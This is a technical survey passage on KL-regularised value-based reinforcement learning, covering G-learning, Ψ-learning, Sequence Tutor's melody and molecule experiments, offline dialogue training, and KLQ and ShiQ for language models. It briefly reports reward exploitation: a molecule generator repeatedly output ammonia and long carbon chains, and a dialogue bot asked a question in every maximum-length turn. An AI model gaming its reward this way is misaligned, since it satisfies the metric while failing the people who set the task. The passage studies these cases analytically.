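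The learning rate probably made the problem worse. Fox and colleagues set it to n^(−0.8) on the nth visit to a state-action pair. In G-learning, each update also shrinks the contribution of earlier samples, so early noise fades. Ψ-learning adds its updates together, so the first sample keeps a weight of 1 while the 400th gets only 0.008, and later data are slow to correct an early error. A constant rate would weight all samples equally, so independent errors would be more likely to cancel, as in the theory of dynamic policy programming.

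*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) points out that this cancellation depends on specific conditions, and that early errors are typically large, so equal weights can give them too much influence. It therefore uses a larger KL coefficient when errors are large. In deep reinforcement learning, successive estimates often share a network and much of their data, which makes their errors correlated. Even so, *StaQ* (2025) found that in simple environments the averaged error fell below the latest error as training went on.

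So the weakness raised in the objection is real, especially when the learning rate decays, but the tests do not show how much of G-learning's advantage came from avoiding it. A fairer test would give both algorithms a tuned coefficient and a suitable learning rate.

### Soft Q-learning and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

With a uniform prior over L actions, the KL penalty is closely related to the policy's entropy H(π):

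−β·KL(π||uniform) = β·H(π) − β·log L

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards entropy directly and drops the last term. When every episode has the same length, or never ends, dropping it changes all policies' scores by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Liu therefore treats maximum-entropy methods and RLHF as the same objective with different references, a uniform policy for maximum-entropy methods and a pre-trained model for RLHF.

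The constant matters when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. In the fixed-cost grid with β = 1, an entropy bonus of up to log 9, or 2.2, per step would outweigh the step cost of 1, so the agent would do better to wander than to reach the goal. The constant also affects bias correction. For the two actions at the start of this section, leaving out the uniform prior's factor of ½ changes the average soft minimum from −0.22 to −0.91, which is further from the true value than the ordinary minimum's average of −0.5.

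Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, extended this approach to neural networks and continuous actions. They called it soft Q-learning, a name later papers also use for G-learning. The sum in the log-sum-exp becomes an integral over actions, which they estimate from samples, and a second network learns to draw actions from the softmax policy. They mainly wanted policies that keep every good way of doing a task, rather than to correct bias. Such a policy explores better when there are several solutions, and it can be a better starting point for learning a more specific skill. They demonstrated both benefits with simulated swimming and walking robots.

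Most of this later work keeps β constant, often at 1, and so loses the gradual move towards Q-learning. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Abbeel and Fox, 2021) restored it by giving each state its own coefficient, inversely proportional to the number of updates the state has received. A newly discovered state therefore starts with cautious updates even late in training. On a chain of five states with noisy rewards, this method learned faster than Q-learning or soft Q-learning with a fixed coefficient.

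It also had the highest average score in four of six Atari games, but Hu and colleagues ran each game only three times and the scores varied widely. In Q*bert, for instance, the method averaged 875 with a standard deviation of 1,254, while the better of the two fixed coefficients averaged 828.

Theory gives little reason to expect a temporary penalty to reduce the total data needed in the worst case. Liu shows that the faster 1/ε rate extends to problems with many steps, but again only when the required accuracy ε is smaller than β. A learner that uses the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum must choose β well below ε, so it does not get the faster rate. This is compatible with G-learning's faster early learning in noisy grids, because Liu's result concerns the hardest problems at a given accuracy.

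The faster rate still holds when the goal is the penalised optimum itself. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) prove a 1/ε guarantee for essentially the G-learning update with a fixed β, on a fixed set of recorded episodes of length H. Their bound includes a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10^48 at β = 1 and H = 10. Modifying the algorithm to deliberately underestimate the value of rarely seen actions removes this factor.

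## Sequence Tutor: Ψ-learning and G-learning with a pre-trained model as the prior

Ψ-learning uses its own previous policy as the prior, and Fox and colleagues tested G-learning with a uniform prior, so neither method had yet used knowledge from a dataset. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used a pre-trained network as the prior. They trained a network to predict the next symbol in a sequence, froze a copy of it, and used the copy's probabilities as p throughout reinforcement learning. A second network, which started from the same weights, learned to balance reward against departure from p. They tested the method on melodies and on molecules written as text. The melody experiment and most of the mathematics first appeared in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), where the method was called RL Tuner.

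Pre-training a sequence model before reinforcement learning was already common in 2016, mainly because learning from random weights is hard. Li and colleagues, for example, pre-trained a dialogue model and then optimised it for hand-written rewards alone, with no term in the objective to keep it close to what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues argued that the available rewards for music and language are too incomplete for this approach. Their own rules cover a few features of a good melody, and the model has to learn everything else from real songs, so they wanted the pre-trained model to keep its influence throughout training.

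### Three losses for one frozen prior

Jaques and colleagues write the penalty coefficient β as c and divide the whole objective by it:

E_π[ Σ_t ( r_t/β − KL( π(·|s_t) || p(·|s_t) ) ) ]

The division does not change the best policy. It only changes the units, so that a reward of β counts as 1 and all values are in nats, as if β were 1. Writing out the KL divergence gives

E_π[ Σ_t ( r_t/β + log p(a_t|s_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ]

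The simplest of their three methods adds log p(a|s) to the task reward and runs ordinary deep Q-learning, in which a neural network takes the place of the table of action values. Its loss on one observed transition is

L_Q = ( r/β + log p(a|s) + γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Q⁻ is a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. The policy always picks the action with the highest Q. This log-prior method favours symbols that earn reward and to which the pre-trained network assigns high probability, but it leaves out the last term of the objective, −log π(a|s), whose average is the policy's entropy. *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016), a post by the first author on the blog of Magenta, Google's music and art project, says this omission led the researchers to implement the other two methods.

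Generalised Ψ-learning restores the missing term. Its action value includes the prior's log-probability for the current action:

Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/β + log p(a|s) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

The entropy term enters when the policy makes its choice, so the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ Ψ(s, a) − log π(a|s) ]

This is the one-step objective yet again, and the same algebra gives the best policy and its value:

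π(a|s) = exp( Ψ(s, a) ) / Σ_a′ exp( Ψ(s, a′) )

V(s) = log Σ_a exp( Ψ(s, a) )

The loss is therefore the log-prior loss with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum:

L_Ψ = ( r/β + log p(a|s) + γ · log Σ_a′ exp( Ψ⁻(s′, a′) ) − Ψ(s, a) )²

"Generalised" refers to the prior, which can now be any policy. With p frozen, Ψ also converges to a finite value for any action that p gives nonzero probability, whereas in the original algorithm it falls towards minus infinity for inferior actions.

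G-learning follows from the substitution Ψ(s, a) = log p(a|s) + G(s, a). In ordinary reward units, the relation is Ψ = β·log p + G. The policy and the loss become

π(a|s) = p(a|s) · exp( G(s, a) ) / Σ_a′ p(a′|s) · exp( G(s, a′) )

L_G = ( r/β + γ · log Σ_a′ p(a′|s′) · exp( G⁻(s′, a′) ) − G(s, a) )²

Apart from the informative prior and a constant β, this is Fox and colleagues' method with a network instead of a table.

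The two methods are equivalent both during learning and at the optimum, at least when they store their values in tables. Suppose that Ψ = log p + G holds for every entry at some point in learning. Substituting this into the bracket of L_Ψ cancels log p(a|s) and leaves the bracket of L_G. Both methods then change the same entry by the same amount, so the relation still holds after the update. Given the same data, learning rate and starting policy, they therefore have the same policy after every update.

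A trained Ψ network is a complete policy and can generate sequences by itself, whereas a G network needs the frozen model to supply p for every symbol. During training, Ψ-learning needs the prior's probability only for the action in the data, while G-learning needs it for every possible next action. Both methods are off-policy, and Jaques and other colleagues later used this property to train dialogue models on recorded conversations.

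If every reward is zero, Ψ = log p solves the equations for Ψ exactly at any discount factor, because the prior's probabilities sum to 1 and so V is log 1, or zero, in every state. This means Q-learning can start from the pre-trained log-probabilities, and training only has to add the effect of the rewards. A network outputs logits, however, which equal the log-probabilities plus a constant that may differ from state to state. The constant cancels in the softmax but not in the log-sum-exp, so a Ψ network that starts from raw logits has the right policy, but its state values are off by that constant.

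### What the missing entropy term changes

The two-token tree from the discussion of KL-control, in which only the text "BA" earns a reward, shows the effect of dropping entropy. With β = γ = 1, the log-prior method assigns these values to the two possible first tokens:

Q(root, A) = log 0.9 + log 0.5 ≈ −0.799

Q(root, B) = log 0.1 + log 0.5 + 2 ≈ −0.996

It therefore always starts with A and never earns the reward. Sampling from the softmax of these values instead gives B a probability of 0.451, which is too high. Ψ-learning and G-learning both give B the correct probability of 0.318.

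| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of B | Objective with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-prior, greedy | −0.799 | −0.996 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Log-prior, softmax | −0.799 | −0.996 | 0.451 | 0.24 |
| Ψ-learning | −0.105 | −0.869 | 0.318 | 0.28 |
| G-learning | 0 | 1.434 | 0.318 | 0.28 |

The reference policy scores 0.10 on the same objective, so the greedy version does worse than no training. At γ = 1, the log-prior method looks for the sequence with the largest log p(y) + R(y)/β, where R is the sequence's total reward. That sequence is the most probable one under the tilted distribution. Always producing it incurs a large KL penalty because it discards the rest of the distribution.

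The softmax version is wrong because the maximum counts only the best continuation of each token. A has two equally likely continuations, so counting only one undervalues A by log 2, or 0.69. After B, one continuation is much better than the other, so ignoring the worse one lowers the value by only 0.13. In general, the method undervalues positions with many good continuations compared with positions that have one. It also favours short sequences whenever the model can decide when to stop, because each extra symbol adds a reward of log p, which is never positive.

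### Teaching a melody model the rules

For the melody experiment, Jaques and colleagues extracted single-voice melodies from 30,000 songs in MIDI format, which stores notes instead of sound. They divided each bar into sixteen steps, and at each step the model chose one of 38 symbols: a note from a three-octave range, a symbol that ends the current note, or one that changes nothing. The pre-trained model was a small recurrent network with 100 memory cells. It predicted the next symbol correctly 92% of the time on held-out data, but the melodies it generated tended to repeat the same note.

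Sequence Tutor's reward function is based on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. A melody should stay in one key, begin and end on the tonic (the key's home note), avoid playing a note more than four times in a row, and use mostly small intervals. It should follow a large leap with a movement in the opposite direction, and its highest and lowest notes should each occur once. It should also contain and repeat motifs, defined here as bars with at least three different notes. The function subtracts 100 points for an excessively repeated note but adds only 3 for a unique highest or lowest note.

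The researchers trained a model with each of the three methods for a million iterations, with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.5. They tried several values of β and reported results for 0.5 because they thought it produced the best-sounding melodies. They generated 100,000 melodies from each model and measured how well the melodies followed the rules.

| Measure | Original model | Log-prior | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
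| Notes repeated excessively | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Correlation with the melody one beat earlier | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
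| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The clearest success is that excessive repetition nearly disappeared, because the penalty for it is so large. At β = 0.5, a penalty of 100 amounts to 200 nats, which multiplies the odds of a note by e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). No ordinary difference in probability under the prior can outweigh that, so the rule almost prohibits excessive repetition. The share of notes in motifs also rose more than tenfold.

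None of the trained models stays in key as well as the original, although the rules penalise wrong notes. Jaques and colleagues write that the log-prior and Ψ models learned to play in key, but their share of out-of-key notes was 1.0% and 0.6%, up from 0.1% in the original. Staying in key was easier for the original because it kept repeating the same note, which gave it few chances to choose a wrong one. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the melodies are much more varied, but the G model played 28.7% of its notes out of key, which is a much larger loss.

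In *Final Report for Individual Project*, Mira (2018) reused the released code with a different pre-trained network and extra rules for the xota, a traditional form from Galicia, Spain. Over five training runs, one set of rules cut excessively repeated notes from 19.7% to almost zero and out-of-key notes from 2.7% to 0.85% on average. This confirms that the method can correct both problems at the same time. Mira later published the work as *Automated composition of Galician Xota* (2023).

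### The reward-only model and the listeners

Jaques and colleagues also trained a model on the music rules alone. It started from the same pre-trained weights as the others, but its reward did not include log p. They used the frozen pre-trained network to score each model's melodies. The reward-only model's average log-probability per note fell to −3.65, a typical probability of 0.026, compared with about −0.25 for the pre-trained network on held-out songs. All three models with a prior had a higher average log-probability than the reward-only model. The G model had the highest, but it scored slightly lower on the music rules. Increasing β raised the log-probability further for all three, as the theory predicts.

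Since 0.026 is about 1/38, Jaques and colleagues conclude that the reward-only model was essentially random from the pre-trained network's point of view. This overstates the result. A policy that really picked among the 38 symbols at random would have an average log-probability of

−log 38 − KL(uniform||p)

This equals −3.64 only if p is uniform, and is lower otherwise. The pre-trained network usually puts most of its probability on a few next symbols, so random notes should score far below −3.65. The reward-only model had moved a long way from the data, but it still played more plausible notes than random selection would.

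The average log-probability also leaves out the part of the KL divergence that penalises a loss of variety. It measures only how probable a model's notes are under the prior, so a model could score very well by always playing the most probable note. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the prior kept the melodies plausible, but it does not measure how close each policy stayed to the original distribution.

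To test whether the rules led to better music, the researchers asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which of two melodies they preferred. They collected 192 ratings and report that each model took part in 92 comparisons, although 192 pairs drawn from four models would average 96 per model. Listeners rated all three trained models significantly higher than the original. They also preferred the log-prior and Ψ models to the G model, with no significant difference between the first two.

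The study shows that people preferred melodies from reinforcement learning with a prior to melodies from a model with a severe repetition problem. Because listeners did not hear the reward-only model, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the prior, which is KL-control's contribution to the method. The entropy term also had no detectable benefit, since the log-prior method lacks it and did as well as Ψ-learning. This is plausible because a listener who hears one melody at a time cannot easily tell how varied a model's output is.

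### A discount of one half

With γ = 0.5, the per-step KL penalties no longer add up to the divergence between distributions over whole melodies, so solving the Ψ and G equations does not give the tilted distribution over melodies. In the two-token tree, this discount halves G for the first token B from 1.434 to 0.717. This lowers the probability of B from 0.318 to 0.185 and the probability of "BA" from 0.280 to 0.163.

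A reward that arrives one bar later is halved at each of sixteen steps, so only 1/65,536 of it remains. The choice of a note therefore depends almost entirely on the prior, the immediate reward and the next few steps. This suits the rules about repetition and key, because the program can check them as soon as it plays a note.

It works less well for rules about whole melodies. The share of melodies with a unique highest note fell in all three trained models. Jaques and colleagues think the likely reason is the small reward of 3 points, but the discount also shrinks that reward. At β = 0.5 the reward is worth 6 nats when it arrives and only 0.006 ten steps earlier, far too little to affect the choice of a note.

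Mira's results fit this pattern. Under the same set of rules, a reward for opening with a quarter rest raised the frequency of such openings from 2.7% to 88.6%, but a reward for ending on a quarter note raised the frequency of such endings only from 0.8% to 1.6%. Mira attributes such differences partly to the distance between an action and its reward, and partly to the number of possible melodies, which grows with every step and makes any particular late event rare in the training data.

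### Why two equivalent methods gave different melodies

The exact solutions for Ψ and G define the same policy, yet the Ψ model played 0.6% of its notes out of key and the G model 28.7%. Jaques and colleagues note that the G model followed the prior more closely. They also suggest that it repeated notes because its policy multiplies the network's output directly by p, and the pre-trained network gives repeated notes high probability. But the Ψ policy contains the same factor of p, stored inside its network, so the difference must come from how the two networks learned.

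One likely cause is their starting point. The 2016 paper says that the pre-trained network supplied the initial weights for the network that learns action values. A Ψ network that starts this way has outputs equal to log p, up to a constant, and its first policy is p. If the G network starts from the same weights, its outputs are also log p, and its first policy is proportional to

p(a|s) · exp( log p(a|s) ) = p(a|s)²

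The policy counts the prior twice, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, become 0.94 and 0.06. This is an inference from the published equations and the description of the initial weights; Jaques and colleagues do not report it. The released code would show whether their implementation corrects for it. G should start at zero so that the first policy equals p.

With a table, the mistake would fade as updates replaced the initial values. A neural network may keep some of it in situations that rarely occur in training. There, it would take twice the reward advantage to change which action the G model prefers. If the prior gives two notes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the less likely note normally needs a reward advantage of 1.39 nats to be preferred, but it needs 2.77 nats when the prior counts twice. The reported runs took the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one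 otherwise. Counting the prior twice squares its probabilities but does not change which is highest, so both methods would have begun by choosing the same notes and then diverged as they learned.

Some of the results fit this explanation. The G model had the highest log-probability under the prior and a lower score on the music rules, as expected if the prior had too much weight. None of its melodies started on the tonic, compared with 0.9% for the original model and 28.7% for the Ψ model. This also fits, because squaring the prior makes an unlikely first note even less likely.

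The out-of-key notes are harder to explain, because the original model hardly ever played any, and squaring p should make them rarer still. But the prior's probabilities depend on context. Once a melody has moved to a wrong note, a network that tends to repeat notes may give the same note a high probability again. The G model's melodies had a correlation of 0.55 with themselves one beat earlier, and Jaques and colleagues described chaotic melodies with repeated sequences, both of which are consistent with this. A few early errors could then lead to long out-of-key passages that are probable given the preceding notes. No experiment has isolated this mechanism.

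Chance variation between training runs is another possible explanation. Generating 100,000 melodies from a model measures that model very precisely, but doesn't show what a second run of the same method would have produced. Mira describes this variation as a serious problem. With a set of rules for slower music, the share of notes in motifs averaged 37% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The share of notes out of key varied much less, by under 0.3 points, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points unless G-learning is far less stable. Several runs of each method, plus a version of G-learning whose final layer starts at zero, would separate these explanations.

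In Mira's project, when the base network had very high training accuracy, the tuned model followed the rules but used only two or three notes. Such a network gives almost all the probability to one continuation, so the log-probability term heavily penalises every alternative. Mira therefore recommends stopping pre-training before the network becomes overconfident. A smaller β would also help, since a larger one would strengthen the prior's preferences.

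Mira also found that the procedure could make melodies worse even without a music reward. In theory, Ψ-learning and G-learning should then return the original model exactly. The log-prior method should still change the model, because it searches for the single most probable melody, which may well be one long repeated note if the network has a repetition problem. If the melodies got worse with Ψ-learning or G-learning, that would indicate errors in the network's value estimates. Running either method without rewards is therefore an easy way to check an implementation, since any change to the model must be an error.

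### Molecules and exploited rewards

*Sequence Tutor* added an experiment on drug design. Chemists can write a molecule as a string in SMILES notation, where letters stand for atoms, and brackets and digits mark branches and rings. A network can learn to write these strings the same way it learns to write text, but many of its strings are invalid, for instance because they open a ring and never close it. Jaques and colleagues pre-trained a network on SMILES strings, then rewarded it for valid molecules with certain chemical properties.

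During training, the share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, so almost two-thirds of the output still described no molecule. Average drug-likeness, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several properties typical of approved drugs, fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The reward included drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. Average logP roughly doubled. Training had increased the total reward partly by raising one component at the expense of another. This is legitimate under the reward as written, but it is a poor result for a system meant to propose drugs.

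During development, the model also exploited the reward in two ways. It repeatedly generated "N", the valid string for ammonia, and it generated long chains of carbon atoms, which have an unrealistically high logP. Jaques and colleagues then penalised strings that were shorter, or had more carbon atoms in a row, than any in the training data.

The KL penalty is not well suited to ruling out such exploits, because it discourages improbable outputs and both exploits use simple strings that are only moderately improbable. At γ = 1, a policy that always writes one string y has a divergence of −log p(y) from the prior. If the pre-trained network writes "N" once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty for writing nothing else is β·log 10,000, or about 9.2β, which a large enough reward will outweigh. This penalty is low because the string is so short. A carbon chain is longer, but after several carbon atoms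 the network may assign a fairly high probability to another, so each extra atom adds little to the penalty.

It is also unclear which of the three methods produced the molecule results. The text refers to Ψ-learning, but the results column is labelled Q. The distinction matters more here than for melodies of fixed length, because the model decides when to end a string. The log-prior method's bias towards short sequences would make "N" more attractive, while Ψ-learning has no such bias at γ = 1.

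## Learning from fixed data, and value-based methods for language models

Ψ-learning and G-learning are off-policy, so in principle they can learn from conversations that other systems held. A company could train a chatbot on its logs and test it before any customer talks to it. This is batch, or offline, reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot try new actions. Ordinary Q-learning is also off-policy, but it usually fails in this setting.

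### Why a fixed batch misleads Q-learning

Q-learning's target includes the highest estimated value among the possible next actions. A neural network outputs a value for every action, but its values for actions that nobody took in that situation are guesses. The highest of many guesses tends to be too high. G-learning reduces this bias, and a large vocabulary makes it worse. If 20,000 words all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 4.

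A learner that can explore will try a word whose value it has overestimated, receive less reward than expected and lower its estimate. A fixed batch has no record of what happens after that word, so the error remains. Updates then carry the error back to earlier states, and the trained policy favours words for which there is little or no evidence.

A KL penalty towards a pre-trained model reduces the problem because the target uses a soft maximum. With β = 1, the errors above raise the soft maximum by at most 0.5 on average, whatever the reference policy. The reference also limits the effect of any single word. A word with reference probability p strongly affects the soft maximum only if its value is overestimated by roughly β·log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million word, this threshold is about 14 at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 0.1, so a weak penalty gives much less protection.

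### Training on other chatbots' conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried this with real users. They put more than 40 chatbots online, with various architectures and training data from films or Reddit, and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. A pre-trained recurrent network with a vocabulary of 20,000 words served as the prior and supplied the initial weights for the action-value network, which they then trained with the generalised Ψ-learning of *Sequence Tutor*.

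The researchers designed rewards that a program could calculate from the text after the conversations had been collected. A bot earned rewards when the user's replies were positive in tone, long or full of laughter (the program counted each "ha"), and when the conversation continued. It also earned rewards for matching the meaning of the user's message and for asking questions. Because the rewards were calculated after collection, the researchers could use the same batch of data to train a separate model for each reward.

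Within a bot's response, the next state is always the old text plus one word, but after the last word it depends on what the user types. The program appended the user's actual reply and estimated future reward using the value of the first word in the bot's next response. Over many records, minimising the squared loss averages these estimates across users' replies, which avoids the optimism of policies conditioned on success.

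Jaques and colleagues compared KL-control with three baselines. The first, Batch Q, is deep Q-learning from the same initial weights without the KL penalty. The second adds dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It evaluates each target several times with different parts switched off and keeps the lowest result, which penalises uncertain values. The third adapts batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to words by drawing candidate words from the prior and picking the one with the highest value.

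Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete BCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 |
| Batch Q | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 |
| Batch Q with dropout | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 11.07 |
| KL-control, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 |
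| KL-control, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 |
| KL-control, Ψ-learning, averaged prior | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.89 | 14.44 |

The five scores for Batch Q add up to 10.92, so its published total of 11.91 is probably a misprint, and dropout seems to have made almost no difference. As a group, the KL-control models scored significantly higher than the baselines. The differences among the three KL-control models are small compared with the published margins of almost 2 points on each total, so they do not show that Ψ-learning is better than Q-learning with a penalty, or that it helps to average the priors of several chatbots, as the last model does.

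Discrete BCQ did worst, although it uses the same prior. One weakness is that the prior only chooses the candidates. A word with a probability of 1% appears among 10 samples about 10% of the time and among 100 samples about 63% of the time, and once it is a candidate, its low probability no longer makes it less likely to be chosen. Jaques and colleagues also point out that the action-value network drifted away from the prior, so its values for ordinary language became unrealistic. The resulting bot's replies were varied because they were close to random.

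Batch Q earned reward easily by asking a question in every turn and always using the maximum of 30 tokens, in phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The KL-control bots instead became cheerful and polite, and users reacted more positively to them.

According to a footnote in the paper, the trained bots drew higher rewards from users than the prior did, but their quality ratings were no better. The penalty did keep offline training from ruining the bot. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the rewards, which cover only part of what makes a good conversation. Their tests of single rewards fit this explanation. A bot trained only on users' sentiment had a total of 15.40, compared with 12.43 for one trained only on similarity of meaning. Training on users' explicit upvotes and downvotes gave only 13.00, probably because people rarely voted.

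Choosing Ψ-learning over G-learning may matter more with fixed data than with fresh data. Ψ-learning's target uses the prior only for the recorded word, so the values of untested words may stop reflecting the prior as training proceeds. G-learning's target uses the prior for every word, so the prior would still offer protection even if the network drifts. The experiment did not include G-learning, so this is a conjecture.

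### From token probabilities to action values

Large language models add other difficulties. Deep Q-learning normally keeps a slowly updated second copy of the network, and some related methods use up to five networks, which takes a lot of memory and compute when each has billions of parameters. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the text, so one-step updates carry it back one token at a time. The model's outputs are also not action values.

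A common solution is to attach a value head, a new output layer with random weights. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, object that this discards the probabilities the network learned in pre-training and keeps only its internal representations. They suggest this as one reason why Q-learning often does worse in published tests on language tasks than supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

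Their alternative trains the token probabilities themselves to represent values, for tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. The loss is the usual cross-entropy of supervised training, but each token in the data is weighted by its estimated value, and the remaining weight is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a token appears 20% of the time in some state in the data, and choosing it leads to an expected reward of 0.5 if all later tokens are chosen optimally. Its trained probability should then lie between 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.5. The trained probability therefore underestimates the true value, especially for rare tokens, which is useful when mistakes cannot be corrected with new data. The final policy multiplies an ordinary fine-tuned model by the exponential of these values, so it is again a tilted distribution.

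Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, where each wrong guess or question loses a point, it scored −13.1, compared with −17.3 for supervised fine-tuning and −14.2 for implicit language Q-learning, an earlier offline method. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, implicit language Q-learning scored slightly higher. When both methods were trained on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT's advantage grew with the size of the pre-trained model. This supports the claim that Q-SFT makes better use of pre-training, although the largest model was only about five times the size of GPT-2 medium.

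### KLQ: writing the action value in terms of the policy

KL regularisation offers a more direct way to start from a pre-trained model. The optimal policy is p·exp((Q − V)/β), where Q is the G function of the earlier sections. Solving for Q gives

Q(s, a) = β·log[ π(a|s) / p(a|s) ] + V(s)

In KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), Brown and colleagues use this equation to define the action value. The policy network supplies π, the frozen reference supplies p, and a new value head supplies V. The policy starts as the pre-trained model, so π equals p and every token in a state has the same action value. In the two-token tree, the optimal probability of starting with B is 0.318, compared with 0.1 under the reference, and V is 0.277. The equation therefore gives B an action value of log 3.18 + 0.277 = 1.434, which is the G value in the earlier table.

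KLQ has no separate policy loss. It generates completions with the current policy, calculates a target for each token and minimises the squared difference between Q and the target. Since Q contains π, this also trains the policy. With γ = 1, the one-step error is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)

and the target adds later errors with decreasing weights:

target_t = Q(s_t, a_t) + δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

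At λ = 0 this is a one-step target. At λ = 1 it is the whole remaining reward minus the KL penalty on later tokens, and it doesn't use estimated values. At an intermediate value such as λ = 0.95, an error at the last token immediately changes the target 20 tokens earlier by 36% of the error's size, rather than after 20 separate updates.

Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ is equivalent to a form of PPO. Consider a cautious version that moves Q only a fraction α of the way to its target, G. Substituting (1 − α)·Q + α·G into the formula for the policy gives

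π_{k+1} ∝ p^α · π_k^(1−α) · exp(α·G/β)

This policy also maximises the expected target minus two penalties, β·KL(π||p) and β·((1 − α)/α)·KL(π||π_k). One version of PPO uses the same two penalties, but with the second divergence reversed to KL(π_k||π). KLQ thus combines the fixed prior of G-learning with the moving prior of Ψ-learning. At α = 0.1, the penalty for diverging from the previous policy has nine times the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference.

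The proof assumes that each step minimises the loss exactly, but a few gradient updates to a shared network do not. The experiments also used α = 1, where the second penalty disappears, and PPO usually clips probability ratios instead of adding this penalty. The theorem therefore explains why the two methods are related, but does not by itself imply that they will perform alike.

### ShiQ: storing values in the logits

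Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, dispense with the value head as well. A model's logits ℓ(s, a) are its log-probabilities plus a number v(s) that may differ from state to state:

ℓ(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), with v(s) = log Σ_a exp( ℓ(s, a) )

Pre-training leaves v(s) arbitrary because v(s) does not affect the probabilities. ShiQ (short for "shifted Q") uses v(s) to store the state's value. To do this, Clavier and colleagues change the soft Bellman equation in three steps.

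The first change replaces the G function with the Ψ function of *Sequence Tutor*, so that the trained model can generate text without the reference.

The second change repairs the starting point. Suppose that v is 12 in one state and 9 in the next, there is no reward, and β = γ = 1. A token with a log-probability of −1 has a logit of 11, but its target is −1 + 9 = 8. The loss then demands a correction of 3 even though the reference policy is already optimal. Since the same weights produce the logits and the probabilities, the correction could disturb a good policy. ShiQ avoids this by measuring everything relative to the reference model's logits and its v:

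β·( ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a) ) = r(s, a) + γ·β·( v(s′) − v_ref(s′) )

If there is no reward and the model's logits equal the reference's, both sides are zero and training changes nothing. The left side is the action value, and W(s) = β·(v(s) − v_ref(s)) is the state value. These two values satisfy KLQ's equation, with W in place of the value head.

The last change deals with rewards that arrive at the end. Splitting the logits into log π and v turns the equation, at γ = 1, into

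W(s_t) = r_t − β·log[ π(a_t|s_t) / p(a_t|s_t) ] + W(s_{t+1})

Substituting the same equation for W(s_{t+1}), and so on to the end of the text, gives

W(s_t) = Σ_{k≥t} ( r_k − β·log[ π(a_k|s_k) / p(a_k|s_k) ] )

ShiQ minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at every position. The final reward appears in the equation for every token, from first to last, so a single update can use it at every position. Such losses are called path-consistency losses, after path consistency learning, a 2017 method. They work off-policy because the optimal policy satisfies the equation on every possible text, however it was produced. In the two-token tree, for example, reward minus log-ratio for t = 1 was 0.277 for all four texts, including those the optimal policy rarely generates. However, the theory requires the data to cover every text the reference model could generate.

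Clavier and colleagues remark that their results generally extend to random transitions, but the path equation then holds only on average, which limits its use for conversations. If the same message sometimes gets a helpful reply and sometimes a useless one, the sum on the right varies while W(s_t) stays the same. No policy can then make the squared loss zero on both records, and training may favour moves with predictable outcomes simply because they reduce the loss.

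Clavier and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere on fixed data, without drawing new samples from it during training. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, ShiQ reached about the same reward and KL divergence as contrastive policy gradient, an off-policy method that compares two scored completions of each prompt, whereas ShiQ needs only one. ShiQ did better than both contrastive policy gradient and a multi-turn form of direct preference optimisation on BFCL-V3, a test of calling software functions over several turns. On this test ShiQ could use the reward for each turn, and token-level values are probably most useful in such settings.

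### AGRO: one consistency condition per prompt

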